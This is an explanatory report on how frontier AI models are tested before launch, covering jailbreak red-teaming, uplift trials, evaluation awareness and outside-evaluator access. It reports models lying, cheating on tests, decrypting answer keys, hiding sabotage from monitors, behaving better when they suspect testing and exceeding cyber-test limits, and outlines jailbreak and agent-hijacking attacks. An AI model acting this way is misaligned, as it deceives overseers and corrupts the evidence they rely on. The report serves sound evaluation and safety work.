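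That improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers had put far more work into the biological protections. An average over all subjects would be misleading, so a developer should set a separate number of hours for each severe hazard.

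AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept AISI from checking whether the final changes worked, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier safeguards. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks its other outside testers had verified, which is useful evidence about those attacks but not about new ones.

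A version of the rule of three also applies to hours. Suppose experts find a jailbreak at a steady average rate of one every T hours. The chance that they find none in h hours is e^(−h/T), which falls to 5% when h is about three times T. Thirty hours without success therefore supports only the claim that the average is above 10 hours. A team that found nothing in 800 hours (a hundred person-days) on this one task could claim an average above about 270 hours. This is only a rough guide, because experts learn as they work and some are much better than others.

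Seven hours is a short time for a criminal group with a serious plan. A popular model also faces thousands of curious people, and only one has to jailbreak it and post the result. An OpenAI spokesperson said testers had spent about 5,000 hours red teaming GPT-5, but SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it. The testers had spread those hours over different risks, and the groups may have found less serious failures than the ones OpenAI cared about most. Still, a total number of hours means little without a breakdown by hazard and the results from the final hours of testing on the released version.

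### When automated tests can replace expert hours

Automation is best at repeating attacks that people already know. Before launching Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing to check that the new safeguards still covered them. A program can run the whole set after every change, which a person would do slowly and might not finish. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters to catch much of the rest.

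Automated searches can also find new weaknesses, though experts still seem to help a great deal. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, using publicly documented techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert-guided ones produced 385 and 231. Per attempt, the expert-guided attacks produced about 12 times as many on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. The random attacks alone showed that both models were weak, so a developer in that position could have waited to bring in experts until it had fixed the obvious problems.

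Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.2% of attacks built the same way would succeed against them. This estimate does not cover unpublished attacks, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a better automated attack may succeed where an older one fails. Expert hours are most useful for models that pass the basic search.

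People also need to check the scores of automated capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's cyber test runs, for instance by looking up answers or attacking systems outside the test. AISI used another model to detect the cheating and thinks it may have missed some cases. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which is another reason to read transcripts.

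AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It also said it was unclear when a cheap test could stand in for a more expensive one. Automation could reasonably replace experts on a task after both have done it on several earlier models and reached the same conclusions. Experts should still repeat a sample of the tests on each new model, because agreement on earlier models may not hold for new ones.

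### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

Testing has diminishing returns, so a developer has to stop at some point. The first 300 trials without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1%, but the next 300 only lower it to 0.5%. Each further halving takes twice as many additional trials as the last. Better elicitation or a few hours with a new expert may then be more useful than another 10,000 runs of the same test.

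The developer should choose the stopping point before it sees any results. Otherwise it can keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and a team runs batches of 300 trials, making a small fix and starting a new batch after any failure. Even if the fixes do nothing, each batch has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. After 14 batches, the team is more likely than not to have had at least one with no failures. If it reports only that batch, its claim to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% is invalid.

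A team should record every batch of tests and use new prompts after each fix. It should also base the final number of trials on how much harm it is willing to risk. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 independent trials of the final version with no failures. If it can't run that many, it has to use a forecasting method, make a weaker claim, or limit how many people can use the model.

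METR, formerly ARC Evals, proposed a practical rule for elicitation in 2024. Testers run the model on practice tasks and sort its failures by cause. They fix every failure unrelated to ability, such as a refusal, a software bug or a prompt that cuts off the instructions, and also work on the deeper problems. They may stop once they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the five most important if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then run the real test on tasks they have not practised on. If a bug or refusal spoils a run, they fix the problem and repeat the run, or count the run as a success.

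An outsider can use the rule to check from the transcripts whether the team stopped too soon. ARC Evals called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. A team could also check its budget, for example by doubling the tokens per attempt until a doubling raises the score by no more than two points. AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 had not reached that point.

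For expert red teaming, the plan should specify the hazard, the number of hours and the skills required. The count of hours should restart whenever the developer changes the safeguards in response to a serious finding. Testers can stop early if they confirm a universal jailbreak, but not because they found nothing serious on the first day. If the launch date arrives before the planned hours are complete, the developer should record the test as unfinished and either delay the launch to finish it or treat the model as having failed.

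## Tests that take weeks or months

Some tests would finish too late for almost any launch date, because what they measure takes weeks to happen. A quick screen can show that a model answers virology questions better than most experts, but it can't show whether a beginner using that model could keep living cells growing, how the model behaves on the third day of a task, or whether it would behave as well if nothing suggested it was being tested.

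### Whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly choose who gets the model, because people who choose to use AI themselves might also be quicker learners. The others use existing resources, usually the internet. Graders who don't know who had the model mark the results, and the researchers compare success rates. Careful researchers also register their main measure beforehand, so that they can't pick the most striking one later.

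*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes an early trial of this kind on GPT-4. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating and releasing a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but chance could explain both differences. The biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, which may partly explain their larger gain. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and nobody did any laboratory work.

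Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, studied the question in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

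The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

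Other results gave weaker evidence that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

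Written tests from the same period produced much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with models of the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the participants were not using them to their full ability.

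#### Why the two results differ

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by doing. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to one.

Bad advice now seems to explain more of the result than it did at first. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the obstacle. But many had requested wrong pieces as well as right ones, and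 the notebooks indicate that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on work may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 in 29) instead of 21% (12 in 56), though some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at that stage anyway.

How long the trial remains reassuring depends on whether participants were held back by a lack of practical skill or by bad advice from the models. A lack of skill would continue to protect the public as models improved, but a better model would not give the same bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

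#### What the trial cost and what it can rule out

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to an organiser's account published by METR (2026). The organiser estimates that two well-known sets of written biology questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and considers skilled staff harder to find than money. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) attributes most of the cost of the company's GPT-4 study to security and to the number of people and hours the study needed.

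Even at that price the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with the one-sided 5% test that they used:

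n ≈ 6.2 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²,

where p is the success rate without the model and q the rate with it. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models had no effect. It suggests only that mid-2025 models probably did not raise novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times within eight weeks. The trial didn't cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or more skilled people, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers.

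Smaller trials are quicker but less conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials with eight and ten participants, neither of which could show a clear effect. Anthropic has used a 16-hour exercise in which people with biology expertise wrote plans with a model's help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An exercise like this can fit into a launch schedule, but an estimate of how long the work would have taken is weaker evidence than results from a comparison group. Zvi doubts that the method will give advance warning of a dangerous model.

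### When newer models arrive before the results

Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Adding new models kept the trial realistic but meant the result applied to a mix of models rather than to any single one. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

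If an old trial found that last year's model gave novices substantial help, this year's stronger model almost certainly does too, and the developer needn't wait for another trial before strengthening its safeguards. The developer can infer much less about the new model from an old trial that found no substantial help.

The results from the internet-only comparison group also remain useful. How well novices do with only the internet had been a major point of disagreement, and both experts and skilled forecasters overestimated it. They expected 12% of that group to finish, and 27% of the group with models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. If a later trial found that 20% of novices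 succeeded with a new model, that result would now be much easier to interpret.

Testers can also use the transcripts to put last year's questions to a new model and have specialists check whether the advice has improved, which should take days instead of months. This works best on steps with a checkable answer, such as choosing the right pieces of DNA. It won't show whether a novice would follow the better advice correctly.

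### How a model behaves over long tasks

A hundred five-minute tests take about as long as one eight-hour run, but adding more short tests doesn't reproduce the conditions late in a long run. By the eighth hour, a model may have met a series of obstacles, built up a long record of its own earlier decisions, and run out of easy, honest ways to reach its goal.

In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the two models' system cards, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned significantly more than earlier models, partly by lying and fixing prices. It promised one customer a refund and then debated whether to pay the $3.50, reasoning that "every dollar counts". If a tester had simply asked it whether a shop should honour a promised refund, it would probably have said yes.

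Rare failures are even harder to catch if a model times them to escape its testers. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the example of a model that plants a security flaw in its code about once in a million requests. To find out whether Sonnet 4.5 could time its behavior like this, Anthropic told it how many times it would run and that testers would examine 10% of the runs. The model had to produce a certain word at least once, but never in a run the testers examined.

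If a model produces the word with probability p in each of N runs, its chance of success is roughly

e^(−0.1pN) × (1 − e^(−0.9pN)).

The chance that the word appears somewhere in the runs but not in the tenth that testers read is highest, at about 70%, when the word appears two or three times on average over all the runs. A model that could keep to that rate would therefore usually escape detection. Sonnet 4.5 could not do so reliably, and no model that Anthropic tried succeeded with more than 1,000 runs. Anthropic repeated the test on Opus 4.6 but had little confidence in the result, because it judged that it had drawn out the model's ability poorly. It had no other test ready.

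Developers can look for rare misconduct with less effort by replaying real work. Anthropic reran 9,000 of its staff's past coding requests on Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. By the rule of three, that puts the rate for similar requests below about one in 3,000, if the check misses very little sabotage. Sabotage may be getting harder to detect. In a separate test, Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task during a long job without alerting a monitor. The side task appeared in Opus 4.5's reasoning 74% of the time, but in Opus 4.6's only 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of runs.

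Long runs can be inexpensive, as AISI's $168 network attacks show, but running many at once doesn't make any single run shorter. Two-day runs that find no problems support a claim about two-day tasks with similar tools and incentives to misbehave. A developer that plans to let customers leave a model working for a month has to test for longer or limit how long the model may run.

### Whether good behaviour in tests is real

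Testers have known for some time that models can often tell a test from ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models also guessed "test" too often, so a model that remarks on being tested may just tend to suspect tests. That suspicion could still change how it behaves.

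#### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

The problem became prominent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13% of one set of automated tests, the model either said it was being tested or refused to continue, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, had less than a week to test the model and saw low rates of deception. Apollo couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

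Running more tests would not have removed that doubt. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts in which Sonnet 4.5 could deceive people to advance its own goals, and the model did so twice. The true rate of such deception is therefore probably below one in 8,000, but only in situations like those Anthropic constructed, and the model often considered that these might be tests.

Anthropic therefore tried to weaken this awareness by suppressing patterns in the model's internal activity that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. These results are better evidence than the raw test scores because they suggest that much, but not all, of the improvement was real.

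*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on LessWrong, says that Apollo couldn't produce meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because the model's evaluation awareness was too high. It objects that Anthropic treated this as a minor procedural matter. The objection is fair. Apollo was right to draw no conclusion, but without one, a developer is in the same position as if it had never commissioned the test.

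*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, so the fact that it made fewer comments about being tested than Opus 4.5 did was not necessarily progress. The model also refused a request to help make test prompts more realistic, on the grounds that this would be deceptive and undermine safety testing.

#### Later cases in 2026

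A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of ability too. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Opus 4.6, during a test of its ability to find obscure facts online, identified the test, then found and decrypted the answers. Its score on those questions therefore did not measure what the testers intended.

Anthropic reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, though the model had improved on most of the company's alignment measures. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that by September the company was saying its models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believed. Anthropic is working on more realistic tests, but it acknowledges that its measures of awareness are imperfect,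 so it can't be sure how much they help.

#### Why evaluators ask to see inside the model

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether it behaves well in general or only when it thinks it's being tested. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, and being able to edit it helps more. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned that it was being tested, its rate of covert misconduct rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence that awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour and wasn't just correlated with it.

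A model may also recognize that it is being tested without saying so. Using tools that read the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model put it into words. An outsider reading only the text would have missed most of it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to be able to read a model's internal activity and use any method the developer has for suppressing test awareness.

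These methods change a model's internal activity, which may disturb more than its awareness, so any extra misconduct could come partly from the interference. If a model behaves well with its awareness suppressed, the developer can say that its good conduct didn't depend on the signals the researchers found, but they may have missed others.

#### Why evaluators ask for earlier checkpoints

Apollo Research is most worried about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers would reject while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can pass a test of the final version only if it picks the right moments to scheme and its reasoning is too obscure to follow. Halfway through training, one of those conditions may not yet hold. A checkpoint from that stage might reason openly about misleading its graders,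 and later training might hide that reasoning without removing the goal.

Apollo proposes that outsiders test a series of checkpoints, examine the training data, and review how the developer responded whenever something went wrong. The review matters because a developer that sees alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after twenty rounds the model may have learned to write reassuring text, and testers would then learn little from reading its reasoning for warning signs.

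Apollo is "very uncertain" that scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody knows whether the tests would catch a scheming model, because nobody has yet seen one emerge in practice. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. Its argument still seems strong enough to justify the easiest version, in which the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints. If the tests find nothing, the developer can say that no sign of scheming appeared at any stage it examined, though a model that hid its goals throughout would produce the same results.

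### Taking slow tests off the launch path

A launch can't wait a year for a trial, but much of the work can happen at other times.

#### Trials on an earlier model

A developer can run a long trial on a model it has already released, then use a quick screen to judge how much more capable the new one is. This works well if the two models score about the same, but poorly if the new one scores much higher, which is when the developer most needs the answer. Testing a version stronger than the one the public will get reduces this problem, because if the stronger version is found to lack a dangerous ability, the weaker one should usually lack it too. METR did this with an early relative of Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic described as better at AI research than the released model.

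Starting long tests early also helps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small written trial in which novices used either a pre-launch checkpoint of Beam or Kimi K3, a model already on the market, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. But Reflection has begun laboratory trials intended for more capable models, so it should have trained staff and a working procedure by the time it needs them.

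#### Tests during training

Apollo doesn't expect its assessments to delay releases, because they can run alongside training. Long tasks can too, if a team starts them on a late checkpoint weeks before launch. The final model may differ from that checkpoint, which is a bigger problem for long tasks because a developer with two days left can repeat a few short tests on the final model but not a two-week run.

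#### Studies on a fixed calendar

METR's organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year, independently of any launch, to check whether the quick tests are still accurate. Companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. Once the participants are in place, adding another model is fairly simple. If evidence were needed constantly, researchers could keep recruiting participants and give them each new model as it came out.

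There would still usually be no trial results for the newest model. Suppose a trial starts every six months and its results come out three months later. The tested models would then be three months old when the results come out, and nine months old just before the next results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 less than eleven weeks apart.

METR accepts this gap only where a developer can reverse its decision. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds that the model helps novices more than expected, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The safeguards must already work, though, because good filters can take months to build. This reasoning doesn't apply if the possible harm is too great to risk even for those months. Nor does it apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights, since the copies can't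 be recalled. That developer should have the trial results before it releases the model.

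## Giving outside experts access before launch

Much of the evidence from slow tests, including Active Site's laboratory trial, comes from outside researchers studying models already on the market. Before launch, outsiders can test only what the developer gives them access to.

Outside experts can help a developer by confirming its safety claims, testing them with independent methods, and supplying expertise it lacks, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025). Without them, the developer alone assesses its own model. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

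### Who gets access, and on what terms

The table shows typical terms, which vary between companies and launches.

| Programme | Who takes part | What they see | Who pays | What they may publish | Can a finding delay the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited experts | Specialists the developer picks | The product or a low-refusal version | The developer | Usually little, as the developer summarises the results | Yes, if the developer agrees |
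| Specialist evaluators | Organisations the developer invites | Checkpoints, low-refusal versions, sometimes the model's reasoning | The developer, donors or both | Their own report, after the developer reviews it | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Government institutes | State experts, under voluntary agreements | Sometimes prototypes and details of safeguards | Taxpayers | Their own reports on some models | Yes, if the developer agrees, though some findings come after launch |
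| Early-access applications | Researchers who apply and whom the developer accepts | Usually a nearly finished model | Researchers' own funders, often with free use of the model | Whatever the access terms allow | Only if they finish in time |
| Bug bounties | Anyone who meets the rules | Mostly the released product | The developer, for valid findings | Usually the flaw, once the developer has fixed it | Rarely |
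| Research access after release | Anyone, or approved applicants | The public version | Researchers, sometimes with credits from the developer | Most results | No, but it can lead to a fix |

None of these programmes gives outsiders a veto. Even the EU Code, which requires outside evaluation of many models, leaves the launch decision to the developer.

Recruited experts are most useful for questions that standard tests leave out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on low-refusal models before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They separately scored how much the model would help a novice and an expert like themselves. The novice scores may be too high, because in Active Site's trial experts greatly overestimated how well novices with models would do.

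Experts can also learn about safeguards from attacks that fail. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI found only three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing ChatGPT Agent, but criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

Specialist evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio bring tests they have already built and used on other companies' models. Other outside testers are commercial firms. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Deloitte, Signature Science and Faculty alongside SecureBio among the groups involved in Anthropic's biology tests.

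A specialist can also review a developer's experiment without repeating it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what an attacker might achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat this training. OpenAI instead shared its methods and results with reviewers over several weeks, changed the experiment in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. Such a review can expose a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still depend on the developer to run it properly.

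Government institutes can bring national-security expertise that private evaluators lack. The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what AISI received to test protections against biological misuse:

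- prototypes of the safeguards;
- low-refusal versions of the models;
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

OpenAI also switched off account bans and some of its protections, so that AISI could attack the others separately.

Not every government gets this much access. An international network of such institutes, now called NAAIMES (2026), has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute labelled data and later designed tasks, but the researchers found no record that it ran a model itself.

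Inviting applications for early access brings in people the developer might not have thought to ask. OpenAI did this in December 2024, when it asked safety researchers to apply to test o3 and o3-mini. But the developer has to read the applications and set up access, and an academic with a new idea may need longer than an evaluator with a finished test. Open applications are therefore better suited to looking for unfamiliar problems than to making a decision about a known problem by a deadline.

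Bug bounties draw many more people, and OpenAI's programme allows good-faith researchers to attack its systems. But a bounty pays for flaws, so participants have little reason to report the hours they spent finding nothing. Without a record of those hours, a developer can't tell whether a bounty with no winners shows strong safeguards or a lack of interest.

After release, researchers can test a model without the developer's invitation. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Such work is the most independent, but it comes too late to inform the launch, and refusals and filters can hide the model's capabilities. Researchers who probe a model may also lose their accounts or face legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note. Many in the field therefore want a "safe harbour", a promise by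 developers not to punish good-faith research.

### Access, information and time

Outside evaluators may get anything from a few days with a chat window to months of access to a model's inner workings. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
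|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Put questions to the model, including checkpoints and low-refusal versions; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | Also retrain it on chosen data, change how it picks words, and see word probabilities and filter responses | Also read and change its internal activity, retrain it towards a chosen goal, and test the filters directly |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | Also the developer's testing methods and tool settings | Also full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and the data used for safety training |
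| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A step change in ability, or a launch that depends on the results |

Each level reduces false negatives in a different way. At AL1, an evaluator can see from the model's reasoning whether a wrong answer came from ignorance, refusal or deliberate underperformance. With filters switched off, the evaluator can tell whether the model itself would have helped an attacker. But the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible questions, so what they find depends on how well they choose.

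At AL2, retraining can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training has suppressed. Word probabilities also make each question more informative. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 100 of them to estimate that rate to within nine percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 30% from a single query, as long as the model answers without reasoning at length first.

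At AL3, an evaluator can look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether hidden behaviour appears. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning alone had not revealed. Those studies used models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used such access to test a closed commercial model.

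Each higher level of access also exposes more information to theft. An outsider can work out details such as a model's size from its word probabilities. An evaluator's retraining data and list of successful attacks would be valuable to criminals. Full access to internal activity could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can limit these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, and logging what they do. Evaluators also need their own safeguards. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to its most sensitive projects by codename.

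Security measures must also keep the model contained. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners. Some cyber tests weaken the model's safeguards, so if an evaluator's test network is poorly isolated, the test can cause the kind of harm the evaluator is trying to prevent.

All of this takes staff time, often in the weeks when the developer is busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with each evaluator and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They think developers could already offer AL2 without much added risk. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) also proposes common access tiers, in a report that Google supported.

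More time, model access or information only partly makes up for less of the others. An evaluator with ten days can use word probabilities to get precise results from fewer queries, but may not have time to read a thousand pages of internal reports. An evaluator who can only query the model might never find a hidden trigger, even after reading the full training record. An evaluator who gets excellent access for one week still falls short of AL1, as Apollo Research and AISI did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

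### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also set out the terms they think they need. In December 2025, Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and colleagues published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It is the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network whose launch event, as listed in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, had speakers from METR, SecureBio and RAND. Under AEF-1:

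- The evaluator has enough access, computing power and time for the question at hand. At a minimum, it can put open-ended questions to the model.
- It keeps conflicts of interest to a minimum and discloses those that remain.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its conclusions.
- It describes its methods and results well enough for readers to interpret them.
- It protects dangerous details and legitimate trade secrets.

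SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. Developers can see its report in advance and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove results for being unflattering. SecureBio tells readers whether redactions affect its conclusions, and states in its public report if its access was insufficient. It also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the questions SecureBio has shared than on the private ones, it may have learned the answers in training.

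AEF-1 is more useful for judging an evaluation afterwards than for planning one. It requires "sufficient" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. Adan and colleagues add that the standard assumes a developer has already given the evaluator access. It therefore can't help a capable group that no developer invites.

### What outside testers have found

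CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows that outside experts can contribute new skills. Its team included specialists in both traditional computer security and AI agents, and it found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but the team then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

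AISI worked for longer on the same product and on GPT-5, starting in May 2025 and continuing through both launches, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. It filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in the product, the monitoring and the enforcement of OpenAI's rules. By OpenAI's account, beating the whole system eventually took sophisticated techniques, and AISI set off many alerts while developing the attack. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

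In 2026, outside testers also found reasons to distrust strong results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship at the time, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 13 hours. METR's staff then read the transcripts and found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

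Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a motive to do badly on a test by suggesting that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the runs without the motive. The scores alone would have been more reassuring than the evidence justified.

Evaluators can also check a developer's reasoning. Anthropic gave METR non-public material so that it could review the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low, though not negligible. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment. In May, METR (2026) said Anthropic had not adequately supported a different part of its case, the conclusion that catastrophic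 risk from automated research was very low.

#### When the evaluator can't reach a conclusion

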